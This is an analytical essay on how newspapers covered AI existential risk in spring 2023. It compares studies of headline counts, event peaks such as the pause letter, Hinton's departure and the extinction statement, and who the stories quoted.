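The May figure also allows a rough estimate for the period of the surge. The previous five months, all after the launch, had 963 headlines, or about 193 a month, and May had about 2.3 times that average. If the existential-risk share had not changed, the number of existential-risk stories would also have risen about 2.3 times. If the share had tripled, there would have been about seven times as many stories, and the change in share would account for more than half of the growth. The finding that volume accounted for nine-tenths of the increase applies to danger language around the launch of ChatGPT, and it may well be wrong for extinction language in the spring of 2023.

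### Anxious headlines

Sanguinetti and Palomo also measured what they call AI anxiety, the unease that comes from portraying AI as something alien and beyond human control. They scored each headline on nine features, including whether AI performed the action, whether the verb suited a human being, and whether the headline asked a question or referred to the future. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to reduce the nine features to three scores, added these together, and scaled the total from 0 to 10.

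The index rose by 10.59 per cent after the launch of ChatGPT. It rose by 61.41 per cent in the regional papers but fell by 6.82 per cent in the national ones, where only El País saw a rise. Three of the regional papers had written little about AI before the launch. Their output on the subject then grew 37.6 times at the Münchner Merkur, 27 times at the Manchester Evening News and 10.7 times at the San Francisco Chronicle. Sanguinetti and Palomo suspect that newsrooms with less experience of the subject were more prone to hype. La Voz de Galicia fits this explanation poorly. It had covered AI steadily and only doubled its output, yet its index rose by 59 per cent, though from the lowest starting point of the ten papers.

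The fall in the national papers is weak evidence against a surge in alarming coverage, because the index is a poor detector of existential-risk stories. Naming people and organisations lowers a headline's score, so a headline about Hinton leaving Google would score lower for containing both names. Questions, personal pronouns and simple wording raise the score, so an article on whether ChatGPT can plan your holiday might score fairly high. The index is also an average per headline, so it cannot replace the share in the identity above. The national papers published 5.4 times as many headlines about AI, and may have published many more frightening ones even if the average headline was slightly calmer.

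One of the four questions behind the index would be much more useful by itself. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, judge whether each headline presented AI as something that could "uprise and escape human control", which is close to the second half of the definition of an existential-risk story. But they reported only a combined result that merged these answers with those on dehumanisation, human obsolescence and dangerous uses such as disinformation. Their dataset is public, so anyone could repeat the question about control for the same headlines and count the answers by month.

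### Opinion pieces in Sweden

The closest thing to a direct count of existential-risk coverage comes from Sweden, and it suggests a small increase. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 1 January 2000 to 25 October 2023. They found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, read them, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three academics divided these between them and sorted each into one of three groups by its main argument.

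| Main argument | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Long-term risk: hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence | 11 |
| Short-term risk: concrete problems here and now | 31 |
| No risk | 32 |

The number of pieces rose markedly from January 2023. Most of the increase was in pieces about short-term risk, while those about long-term risk rose only modestly. Bruinsma and colleagues show this in a cumulative chart but do not give separate totals for before and after ChatGPT, so readers cannot calculate a growth rate.

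Unlike the other two studies, this one separated existential risk from fraud, bias and unemployment, and had people read whole texts. Its period also includes the entire surge. But with only 11 pieces in nearly 24 years, a single writer can change the result, and one mathematician wrote four of them. Each piece had only one coder, so there is no way to tell how often the three coders would have disagreed. One of the researchers had also published an opinion piece in February 2023 under the headline that scaremongering about AI conceals the real problems. The team disclosed this and had somebody else code the piece.

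A more basic difficulty is that the Swedish articles are opinion pieces, not news reports. A statement about extinction signed by 350 experts is news that day even if nobody in Sweden wants to argue about it, whereas opinion pages depend on who submits an article and what the editor accepts. Bruinsma and colleagues contrast the Swedish debate with the prominence of long-term risk among AI developers in the United States. Their result is good evidence that extinction did not dominate the Swedish opinion pages, but it is little evidence of how often Swedish readers saw the subject in the news. Their study also shows that the argument predated the pause letter, since on 18 February 2023 a piece in Göteborgs-Posten had already accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette.

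### The level before the surge

The size of the rise also depends on the starting year. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, counted the articles with AI as a main subject in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal for each year from 2010 to 2024. There were very few until 2015. The number then grew to a peak in 2019, fell, and rose sharply in 2023. The exact growth is hard to work out because the paper gives the yearly totals only in a chart.

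Ryazanov and colleagues describe coverage before ChatGPT as already "historically high". Coverage in these three newspapers was also high compared with the early 2010s, but they published less about AI in the year to June 2022 than in 2019. Vicsek, quoted in a Corvinus University of Budapest article about the study, says coverage had begun to recover by the time ChatGPT appeared. The surge in AI news would look smaller measured from 2019 than from 2022.

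Vicsek and colleagues also provide the best available estimate of how rare existential-risk stories were before the surge. They examined all 208 articles mainly about AI that the three papers published between July 2021 and June 2022. Only a few mentioned a threat to the existence of humanity. The researchers list every type of cost that appeared in at least 5 per cent of the articles, and existential threat is not on the list, which suggests that at most ten articles mentioned it. A looser category, for unforeseen risks and AI as a "run-away train", appeared in 9 per cent, or about 19 articles.

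Ten articles a year is less than one a month from three of the largest newspapers in the United States combined. From such a low base, a few extra stories produce a large growth rate. If the three papers had together published five existential-risk stories a week in the spring of 2023, coverage would have risen more than twentyfold but still been less than one story a day. A report on the surge should therefore always give the number of extra stories along with the multiple.

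Cision's *2023 AI Media Landscape Report* (2023) covers a much bigger collection, over 390,000 news articles about AI from July 2022 to July 2023, but does not measure coverage of existential risk separately. Cision, which sells media monitoring, sorted the articles by computer into seven topics: labour, art, privacy, ethics, politics, crime and the military. Labour was the largest, with 85,640 mentions. A story about the extinction statement could have been counted under ethics, politics or no topic at all.

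Cision's measure of tone is no substitute either, because negative coverage peaked at 17 per cent in the week of 10 April, when none of the three main events took place. The company attributes the peak to news about AI in crime prevention, fake content and Chinese AI development.

### Was it a media storm?

It is tempting to call the events of that spring a media storm, but the term has a technical meaning. Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave (2014), in *Two faces of media attention*, define it as a sudden surge in coverage of an item that produces high attention for a sustained period. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, set out the three thresholds that turn this into a test:

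1. Coverage rises by at least 150 per cent over the previous week, to two and a half times its level.
2. The item takes up at least 20 per cent of the front page.
3. The coverage lasts for at least a week.

Walgrave and colleagues admit that these numbers are "somewhat arbitrary". By this measure, the front page of The New York Times had 112 storms from 1996 to 2006, about ten a year, including those about the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Columbine school shooting and Hurricane Katrina.

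Existential-risk stories probably passed the first threshold at least once. They had been so rare that two or three extra articles in a quiet week would be enough, although nobody can confirm this without weekly counts. Whether AI news as a whole passed it is less certain. A tenfold rise between November and May, spread evenly over 26 weeks, is about 9 per cent a week, but the coverage did not grow that evenly. The Decoder reports that articles about ChatGPT and other chatbots peaked on 7 and 8 February, around the time Microsoft announced its new Bing, so if AI did cause a media storm in early 2023, it may have been about search engines.

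The front-page threshold is much harder to meet. The New York Times ran 31,034 front-page stories in the 11 years that Walgrave and colleagues studied, or about 54 a week. To reach 20 per cent, it would have had to run about 11 front-page stories on the danger of human extinction in one week, or somewhat fewer if its front page now holds less. That seems unlikely, because the paper was also covering the war in Ukraine and, in late May, the negotiations over the US debt ceiling. Vicsek and colleagues think that coverage of AI as a whole may have made up a substantial share of the news after ChatGPT was released, but they did not measure that share.

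It is also unknown whether existential-risk coverage stayed high for a full week after any of the events. Stories about the danger appeared over many weeks, but they may have come in short bursts after different events, which would not meet the third condition.

Walgrave and colleagues compared front-page coverage with hearings in the US Congress and found that each additional story on a subject went with a larger increase in hearings during a media storm than at other times. Someone who calls the spring of 2023 a media storm may therefore seem to be claiming that its coverage had this extra influence on politicians. The present evidence is not enough to show that the surge was one. The front-page test, at least, would be easy to carry out, because it would mean reading only 69 front pages of The New York Times, from the first reports of the pause letter on 29 March to the Clifford stories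 on 5 June.

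## When the surge peaked and which event drove it

By most published measures, AI news reached its spring high in May 2023. The peak day and the event behind it depend on what one counts. Stories about ChatGPT peaked on the day of the Senate hearing, while the AI article with the most engagement (likes, shares and comments on social media) was about Hinton's departure from Google. The extinction statement is the most likely peak for existential-risk stories, because almost every story about it counts as one. However, there is no daily series for these stories, and several of the available datasets end within two days of the statement's release.

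### A rise that began before the pause letter

The news already covered AI heavily before any of the three main events. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, used Media Cloud to chart online stories about ChatGPT for Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*. Coverage was modest at first and picked up in January and February 2023. Around that time, BuzzFeed announced that it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft built a chatbot into its search engine Bing, and Google announced a rival called Bard. Television stations also began running stories about chatbots almost daily in early 2023. Business channels, led by CNBC, covered ChatGPT more than cable news channels did, so much of this early coverage was probably about companies and their products.

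Headline counts rose just as early. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) reports 748 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023, so the number nearly doubled each month on average.

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, collected 671 British headlines containing terms such as "ChatGPT", "AI" or "Bard". Their sample ends on 30 May, the day of the extinction statement.

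| Month in 2023 | Headlines | Headlines per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 38 | 1.2 |
| February | 133 | 4.8 |
| March | 127 | 4.1 |
| April | 178 | 5.9 |
| May (to the 30th) | 195 | 6.5 |

The biggest jump came in February. March was slightly lower, although it included the release of GPT-4 and the first three days of coverage of the pause letter. The rise in April may be a delayed effect of the letter, since most of the follow-up would have appeared after 31 March, but monthly totals aren't enough to confirm that. The increase from January to May is fivefold, as Roe and Perkins write in their results. In their conclusion they write that it is threefold, which doesn't match their table.

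The evidence for a peak in May is also weaker than it looks. Roe and Perkins report that six of their seven newspaper groups published the most headlines in May, but their table shows this for only four. The Daily Mail had the same number in April and May, while The Times and a combined group of smaller papers had more in April. Most of the increase from April to May came from The Independent, which published 14 more headlines, while all the other papers together added about three.

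Roe and Perkins put 248 of the headlines, or 37 per cent, under the theme "impending danger". They don't break the themes down by month, so the figure can't show when the warnings became more common. The theme is also broad, covering both Musk's warning of "annihilation" and a Daily Mail headline about robots putting a quarter of jobs at risk.

### A baseline for a rising subject

This early growth makes it hard to set a baseline. A flat average from January would attribute to the pause letter growth that was already under way. Extending the trend would set the baseline too high for almost any event to stand out. If headlines had kept growing as they did from December to February, the 2,716 in February would have become nearly 19,000 in May. In Roe and Perkins's data, the number of headlines per day actually rose by only 37 per cent from February to May.

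A better baseline uses the number of AI stories on the day itself:

expected existential-risk stories = all AI stories that day × existential-risk share before the surge

Suppose, hypothetically, that 3 per cent of AI stories mentioned existential risk before the surge, and that on a later day newspapers published 200 AI stories, 40 of them about existential risk. The expected number is 6 (200 × 0.03), so the excess is 34. The event may have added some of the 200 stories, which would make the expected number slightly too high. But even if it added 30, the error would be only about one story (30 × 0.03).

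With this baseline, a researcher could date the peak and test its cause in five steps:

1. Plot existential-risk stories and all AI stories for each day from 1 January to 30 June, without smoothing.
2. Calculate the earlier share from 1 January to 13 March, the day before OpenAI announced GPT-4.
3. Fix the event windows before looking at the counts. Seven-day windows would run from 29 March to 4 April for the pause letter, 1 to 7 May for Hinton, 16 to 22 May for the Senate hearing and 30 May to 5 June for the extinction statement.
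4. Add up the excess in each window, and record the highest single day separately.
5. List the other AI news in each window, and read a sample of the stories to see what prompted them.

The short windows are important because the 2023 events were only weeks apart. A University of Vienna thesis, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026), compared the month before and the month after the releases of GPT-1, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Month-long windows work for releases that are years apart. Around 1 May 2023, though, the month before would contain most of the pause letter coverage, and the month after would contain both the Senate hearing and the extinction statement.

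Paluch's thesis is still a useful model because he registered his hypotheses and statistical methods before running the main analysis. A researcher who tries windows of three, seven and fourteen days and then reports only the most striking result can make almost any event look decisive. The results also suggest that tone is a poor way to find a peak. In 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets, average tone changed reliably only after the release of GPT-3, and not after the launch of ChatGPT, which received far more public attention.

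### The busiest days

The only published daily figures that allow a comparison between the events seem to be those of Yadlin and Marciano (2024), in *Hallucinating a political future*. They collected 16,600 English-language news items with "ChatGPT" in the headline or subject, published between its launch and October 2023. That is about 50 a day. The three busiest days each had more than 150:

| Day in 2023 | Items | Main story |
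|---|---|---|
| 7 February | 153 | Google unveils Bard |
| 2 May | 155 | Hinton leaves Google |
| 16 May | 171 | Altman testifies in the Senate |

Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement is on the list, so neither can have produced a day with more than 153 items. There are several problems with concluding that the Senate hearing drove the surge.

The search favours Altman because he ran the company that made ChatGPT, which gave journalists a good reason to name the product in headlines about his testimony. A headline such as "AI could lead to extinction" does not contain "ChatGPT" and might not have been counted. Hinton's 155 items are a high count given that he had never worked on ChatGPT.

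The differences are also small. The date of Hinton's departure had two more items than the date of Bard's launch. Even if news items appeared independently, chance would often produce a gap of 16 between two such days, and syndicated copies add further variation. All three dates were Tuesdays, so a careful analysis would compare each with other Tuesdays, in case newsrooms publish more on some weekdays.

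A daily record favours events that everybody covers at once. If the pause letter had produced 100 items a day for five days, and the hearing had produced 171 on the first day and 50 on each of the next four, the hearing would have had the higher peak but the letter would have had more coverage in total (500 items to 371).

Most importantly, a story about the hearing need not mention extinction. According to Yadlin and Marciano, reports repeatedly described senators wondering whether ChatGPT would turn out to be like the printing press or the atomic bomb, which a reporter could repeat without mentioning the end of humanity. If a quarter of the 171 items qualified as existential-risk stories, there would be about 43 such stories. If nine-tenths of the items about the extinction statement qualified, 48 items would be enough to overtake the hearing. Both proportions are guesses, but they show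 how the busiest day for ChatGPT could differ from the busiest day for existential risk.

Yadlin and Marciano picked the three days to get a manageable set of articles to read closely, and they say that explaining the peaks was not their aim.

### Monthly figures from Spain

A Spanish study comes closer to the subject of existential risk but has only monthly figures. In *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026) collected 2,705 articles about AI published by six Spanish news outlets between December 2022 and November 2023. They sorted the passages containing the word *riesgo* (risk) by who or what was in danger, and one category was "risks to civilisation and humanity".

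| Month in 2023 | AI articles | Mentions of risks to civilisation and humanity | Mentions per 100 AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 234 | 25 | 10.7 |
| May | 316 | 31 | 9.8 |
| November | 411 | 42 | 10.2 |

The number of mentions of threats to humanity rose between April and May, but the number of AI articles rose faster, so the rate per article fell slightly. The rate was nearly the same in November. The peaks in these mentions seem to have followed the amount of AI news in these outlets, much as in the comparison of coverage before and after ChatGPT's launch.

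García-Orosa and colleagues connect the 31 mentions in May with the extinction statement. That is hard to accept without daily figures, because the center released the statement on 30 May, with only two days of the month left. Heavy coverage on those days could explain the six extra mentions, but Hinton's interview and the Senate hearing could explain them just as easily, and neither is on the researchers' list of influential events. June, when most of the follow-up to the statement would have appeared, had only 221 AI articles.

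They have a similar problem with the pause letter. They use the date printed on it, 22 March, and look for its effect in March, but the press didn't take it up until the 29th, so its effect would show up mainly in April. None of the main events took place in April, yet it had 80 mentions of AI risks of every kind, more than the 69 in May, which fits a delayed response to the letter.

The category is also wider than existential risk, since it includes disinformation campaigns and autonomous weapons. One article can contain several mentions, but an article that warned of extinction without using the word "risk" would not count.

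In the Spanish data, coverage was highest in November, when Britain held its AI Safety Summit and OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman. May should therefore be described as the spring peak, not the peak for the year.

### Engagement and searches

Hinton ranks first when the measure is how readers reacted to the news. Corzo (2023), in *The narratives shaping Artificial Intelligence discourse in 2023*, reported figures from NewsWhip, which tracks reactions to news on social media. Articles about AI received more than 17 million engagements in the first five months of 2023, compared with 15.8 million in all of 2022. The monthly average rose from about 1.3 million to 3.4 million, a 2.6-fold increase.

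The New York Times story about Hinton was the most engaging AI article of the year to that date, with over 88,000 engagements. Corzo credits it with the biggest spike in public interest so far, but it accounts for about half a per cent of the 17 million engagements. Most of the interest in AI that spring was spread over thousands of other articles, many of them unrelated to Hinton or extinction.

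NewsWhip sells this kind of monitoring, and Corzo's article ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration. The company had an interest in showing that AI was a lively topic worth tracking, but no obvious interest in favouring Hinton over the pause letter. A bigger limitation is that the article came out on 1 June, two days after the extinction statement, when stories about Hinton had been collecting reactions for a month. The ranking is therefore a fair comparison of Hinton's departure with the pause letter, but not with the statement.

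| Measure | Pause letter | Hinton's departure | Senate hearing | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most ChatGPT items in a day (Yadlin and Marciano) | 153 at most | 155 | 171 | 153 at most |
| Engagement with its top article (Corzo) | less than Hinton's | over 88,000 | less than Hinton's | too early to tell |
| Days of coverage that the UK headlines could include (Roe and Perkins) | 63 | 30 | 15 | 1 |

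The number of stories and the engagement with them can easily peak at different events. The Senate hearing was public, so every newsroom could report it on the same day, and readers could choose among many similar articles. Hinton gave his interview to one newspaper, the New York Times, which published the original story on 1 May and received the reactions. The count of ChatGPT items peaked a day later, when other outlets had followed up.

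Engagement also depends heavily on who is involved. A Musk tweet about Twitter's use of AI drew over 191,000 engagements, more than twice as many as the Hinton article. A Reuters article on Musk's plans for a ChatGPT rival called TruthGPT drew 61,000. Stories about the pause letter also had the advantage of Musk's name, which appeared in almost every headline, according to AllSides' *Tech Experts, Including Elon Musk, Call for Pause on AI Development*, but Hinton's departure still drew more engagement.

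Later comparisons often use a different unit. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts Hinton's departure with that of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about superintelligence. Coxon's post on X had more than 100 million views within days. That is over a thousand times the Hinton article's engagement count, but the two figures aren't comparable, because a view requires only that a post appear on someone's screen, while an engagement requires a reaction. Lichtenberg also points to research on how beliefs spread in crowds, which suggests that a message can spread widely for fairly arbitrary reasons, such as which accounts share it first. A spike in engagement is therefore poor evidence that an event mattered more than a similar earlier one.

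Ryazanov and colleagues report that Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "AI" shot up immediately after the chatbot's launch, whereas the Tow Center found that online news took about two months to catch up. People look up things that are new to them, and by May many of those curious about ChatGPT had already learned what it was. So a low level of searches for "AI" on 30 May would not show that the extinction statement went unnoticed.

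People who use search data can also mistake an event near a jump for its cause. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, concerns a sudden rise in Google's index for "AI risk" and "AI safety" on 5 June 2025, which ended just as suddenly on 2 August. The European Commission consultation on high-risk AI systems that one participant suggested as the cause was launched on 6 June, a day after the rise began. A change in how Google calculated the index could also produce such an abrupt start and end, though nobody in the discussion established that this happened.

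In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, the index of AI anxiety in headlines began to fall in March in both national and regional newspapers, while the number of headlines kept rising until May. The index gives lower scores to headlines that name people, which may explain part of the fall.

### Other news in the same weeks

The pause letter is the hardest event to isolate. GPT-4 had come out two weeks earlier, Google had opened Bard to the public a week after that, and the Chinese company Baidu had its own chatbot, Ernie Bot. Reporters discussed these products in their stories about the letter. Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023), for example, presents the letter as a sign that some of the biggest names in technology were not convinced society was ready for ChatGPT and GPT-4. The letter itself might not have been written without GPT-4.

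Other news of that week was more closely tied to the letter. *Widening Overton Window*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Yudkowsky's article in Time, his appearance on Lex Fridman's podcast, remarks by members of Congress, and a White House briefing at which a Fox News reporter asked about the danger to humanity. A researcher has to decide which events were rival causes of the surge and which were consequences of the letter. GPT-4 would have been news without the letter, so stories about it count as background coverage. The White House question was probably a result of the letter or of Yudkowsky's article, which was a response to the letter. Subtracting it as unrelated news would understate the letter's influence.

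There are fewer obvious alternative explanations for the existential-risk coverage in Hinton's window. The main competing AI story on 2 May was the start of the Hollywood writers' strike, which was partly over AI screenwriting. Strike stories would raise that day's count of AI stories but rarely its count of existential-risk stories, so the existential-risk share is a safer measure for this window than the number of AI stories.

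Existential risk from AI was already in the news when the extinction statement came out. On 26 May, four days before the statement, Fortune's *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (2023) described worries about existential risk as "becoming harder to ignore". The article cited Hinton and a 2022 survey in which about half of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, possibly including extinction, above 10 per cent. Such articles raise any baseline drawn from late May.

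### Stories that belong to several events

Later articles also mention earlier events. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*, an Associated Press story about Hinton, mentions that Bengio signed a "petition" in late March for a six-month pause. Goudarzi's article on the extinction statement describes the March letter in its second paragraph and names Hinton among the statement's signatories. Separate searches for the letter, Hinton and the statement could count Goudarzi's article three times.

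Long event windows cause the same problem even if the researcher never searches by name. In an invented example, two events are 14 days apart, each has a 21-day window, and the baseline is one existential-risk story a day.

| Days | Window | Stories | Expected | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | First event only | 70 | 14 | 56 |
| 15–21 | Both events | 60 | 7 | 53 |
| 22–35 | Second event only | 50 | 14 | 36 |
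| Total | | 180 | 35 | 145 |

The first event gets an excess of 109 stories (56 + 53) and the second gets 89 (53 + 36). The total of 198 exceeds the 145 stories the newspapers published above the baseline because both counts include the 53 from the third week.

Ending the first window when the second event begins removes the double counting, but it also reverses the ranking, with 89 excess stories for the second event and 56 for the first. Every story from the third week now counts toward the second event, including any that journalists were still writing about the first.

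The seven-day windows for 2023 don't overlap, so they avoid the arithmetical error, but they can't show what prompted each story. To determine that, someone has to read each article and assign it to the event that prompted it, usually the one in the opening paragraphs. Goudarzi's article would belong to the extinction statement and the Associated Press story to Hinton's departure. Fortune's article of 26 May might not belong to any of the events, and the researcher should keep a separate category for such cases instead of assigning them to the nearest window.

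Counting stories by the event that prompted them would give each event a fair number, but some events also increased coverage of others. The stories of 30 May would be assigned to the extinction statement, but it made news partly because Hinton had signed it, and his departure had been reported around the world four weeks earlier.

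## Who was quoted, before and during the surge

Before 2023, few of the people who told the British press that AI might end humanity were building AI. The best known were an astronomer, a philosopher, a physicist and the head of an electric-car company. By the end of May 2023, reporters could cite Hinton and the chief executives of three leading AI companies for the same warning. That looks like a large change in who speaks about the danger, but nobody seems to have counted the sources in a large sample of existential-risk stories from that spring. Existing counts cover AI news in general, and most stop before the surge or begin after it.

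### How to count sources

Media researchers say that people have standing when journalists treat them as speakers with views of their own, rather than only as people others talk about. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) takes the idea from research on the abortion debate. A report that Musk signed the pause letter gives him standing only if it also reports his views.

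A count of standing could work like this:

1. For each article, list everyone whose words the journalist quotes or paraphrases. List separately everyone whom the article only mentions.
2. Count each person once per article, however often the name appears.
3. Assign each person to a company, a university, a campaign group or a government, going by their main job on the day of publication.
4. Record in a separate column whether the person supports the warning about extinction, disputes it or does not discuss it.
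5. Divide each group's appearances by the total. Do the same for the few most quoted people, to see how concentrated the coverage is.

Critics need a separate column because a count by employer alone would hide disagreements such as the one between Emily Bender and Yoshua Bengio, who both work at universities.

Suppose that 10 existential-risk stories in February contain 20 appearances by quoted people, and 16 stories in May contain 40. These numbers are invented:

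| Quoted people | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 (30%) | 18 (45%) |
| Universities | 8 (40%) | 12 (30%) |
| Campaign groups | 4 (20%) | 4 (10%) |
| Governments | 2 (10%) | 6 (15%) |
| Total | 20 | 40 |
| Critics of the warning, from any group | 5 (25%) | 8 (20%) |
| Three most quoted people | 7 (35%) | 20 (50%) |

Journalists quoted academics 50 per cent more often in May, but academics' share fell from 40 to 30 per cent because quotes from company sources increased faster. Critics also appeared more often, but their share fell. The coverage became more concentrated, with three people accounting for half of all appearances in May.

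How Hinton is classified could change these shares substantially. Suppose he accounts for six of the 12 university appearances in May. A coder who still listed him under Google would raise the companies' share to 60 per cent and cut the universities' to 15 per cent. A published count should show the results with him listed under each.

Joint statements, which made up two of the three main events of the spring, cause a similar problem. A story that quotes the extinction statement quotes the Center for AI Safety. It may mention signatories such as Altman and Hassabis, but it doesn't quote them unless it includes words of their own. If a coder counted every named signatory as a speaker, company bosses would seem to dominate the story even when the reporter had interviewed only Hendrycks.

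Counting who speaks can give a completely different result from counting who is mentioned, as Zai and colleagues found when they counted the same articles both ways. They searched for print articles about AI from 14 November 2020 to 17 November 2022 in one quality paper and one tabloid from each of the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland. Of 2,594 articles, 1,588 contained an interpretation of AI, for example as a boost to the economy or a threat. Eleven people recorded who made each of the 6,841 interpretations. Separately, the researchers used a program to look for named people and organisations that were the subject of a sentence.

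| Speaker | Human coders | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Companies | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| Others | 9.3% | 13.2% |

Politicians had the most to say about AI by the program's count, but very little by the human coders' count. The program would count the sentence "President Biden met the executives" towards the politicians' total, although Biden says nothing in it. It also undercounts journalists, because they rarely name themselves in their own articles. That does not explain the whole gap, since the politicians' share without the journalists is still about 9 per cent by hand and 38 per cent by program.

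Zai and colleagues report no significant difference between the two counts, with a p-value of 0.22. That must be a mistake, because the chi-squared they print (56.2 with seven degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value far below 0.001.

### The people who warned about AI before 2023

Nerlich describes the main speakers in the roughly 200 UK press articles she studied. Two of them, Ray Kurzweil and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, were already in the coverage in 2007 as guests on a BBC series about the future. Kurzweil, who predicted that people would merge with machines, then disappeared from the articles, but Bostrom stayed. In 2012 Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies. Rees and his centre dominated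 the discussion for some years.

The physicist Stephen Hawking entered the coverage in 2014 with an article in The Independent, written with Stuart Russell and two other scientists. Musk's name appeared more often from 2015, by which time he had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat". The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt was one of the few people to object. He pointed out that even stupid programs could be dangerous if there were enough of them.

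In 2023 Nerlich saw Hinton as the new player, and she also gave leading parts to Altman, OpenAI and ChatGPT. Some of the earlier speakers remained. Musk and Russell signed the pause letter, and Rees told The Independent on 4 June that AI threatened disasters on the scale of a pandemic but would not bring the death of humanity. Rees, one of the longest-standing voices on existential risk, was now making more cautious claims than some of the newcomers.

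Nerlich's survey is good evidence of when people entered the British debate, but not of each person's share of it, because she does not count how often each person appears.

Hinton had already appeared in Canadian news about AI before the surge. Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues (2023), in *Entraîner l'actualité*, analysed 7,244 articles about AI that two French-language and three English-language publications ran between 2012 and 2021. They used a program to find the names of people and organisations, and interviewed 14 journalists. Hinton appeared more often in the English articles and Bengio in the French ones. Computer scientists working on AI were the main experts in both languages, and no critical AI researcher appeared more than 40 times over the ten years.

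Three members of the team reported in an article for the general public, *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), that Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles, which would be about 5 per cent of the sample. Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, appeared more often. A journalist explained the preference for computer scientists by asking who could be better to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it".

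These figures count names, so they have the same weakness as the program that Zai and colleagues used. Musk and Zuckerberg run large companies and could appear in many articles without saying anything about AI. The interviews are better evidence that journalists went back to the same few experts. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a similar finding from a study of 30 years of news in the United States and the United Kingdom, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the media space. Only 6 per cent of the experts in that study were women.

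Hawking was the most cited critical voice in the Canadian articles, with only 71 mentions. He was famous in Britain for warning that AI "could spell the end of the human race", whereas in 2023 "critic" often meant someone like Bender, who thought such warnings were nonsense. Two researchers could therefore agree that critics were scarce while counting people with opposite opinions.

The article by Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, published on 20 April 2023, describes Bengio, Hinton and their colleague Joëlle Pineau as people who advocate the development of AI in interviews and have a vested interest in its success. Bengio had signed the pause letter three weeks before the article came out, and the New York Times published its interview with Hinton 11 days after. For Canadian readers, part of the change that spring was that familiar experts had begun to say different things. A count of names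 would not show this change, since Hinton counts as one source whether he is praising AI or warning about it.

### Who predicted the apocalypse before ChatGPT

Zai and colleagues' figures also show who spoke about the end of humanity just before the surge. Their category of apocalyptic interpretations covers AI destroying humanity, escaping its control or becoming superior to it. This is slightly broader than existential risk, because an article can call AI superior to people without expecting it to harm them. The percentages in the last column come from dividing the published counts.

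| Speaker | All interpretations of AI | Apocalyptic ones | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 4,280 | 175 | 4.1% |
| Companies | 916 | 21 | 2.3% |
| Scientists | 790 | 21 | 2.7% |
| Civil society | 586 | 51 | 8.7% |
| Politicians | 222 | 3 | 1.4% |
| Military and courts | 47 | 6 | 12.8% |

Most of the apocalyptic interpretations came from the journalists themselves. Of the 102 that came from somebody else, half came from civil society (campaign groups, ordinary citizens and experts who are not scientists) and 21 came from people at companies. Those from companies predicted that AI would bring a wonderful future nearly seven times as often as a terrible one (144 to 21).

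This sample is the best available baseline for testing the claim that the AI industry took over the warnings in 2023. It ends 13 days before the launch of ChatGPT, so it includes none of the surge. Someone could apply the same categories to the same eight newspapers for the spring of 2023. Because the baseline has only 102 cases, the companies' true share before the surge could be anywhere from about 14 to 29 per cent. A share of 40 per cent in the spring would therefore be strong evidence of a shift, but 25 per cent would be weak evidence.

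### Evidence from 2023

Ryazanov and colleagues, whose sample is the largest that includes the spring, found more statements and more mentions of leaders in sentences about AI after ChatGPT's launch. The label Statement, which marks somebody saying or reporting something, appeared 1,242 times in the six months before the launch and 13,004 times in the six months after it. Its share of all labels rose from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent. The label Leadership, which marks words such as "CEO", appeared 303 times before the launch and 3,944 times after it, and its share rose from 0.6 to 1.1 per cent. Neither change is likely to be due to chance.

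They conclude in their abstract that the discussion had become increasingly centred on "experts and political leaders". They did not check who was making the statements, so the data support a weaker claim. In one of their own examples, the speaker is the New York Times, reporting on Google's "code red". AI itself was the speaker in only 119 sentences after the launch. Their example of Leadership calls Altman a tech titan without quoting him, and the label groups him with senators and prime ministers.

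As with the danger labels, comparing two half-years can't show whether the increase came in the spring. But the program also marks the speaker of each statement, so anyone with the data from Ryazanov and colleagues could list the speakers by month to find out.

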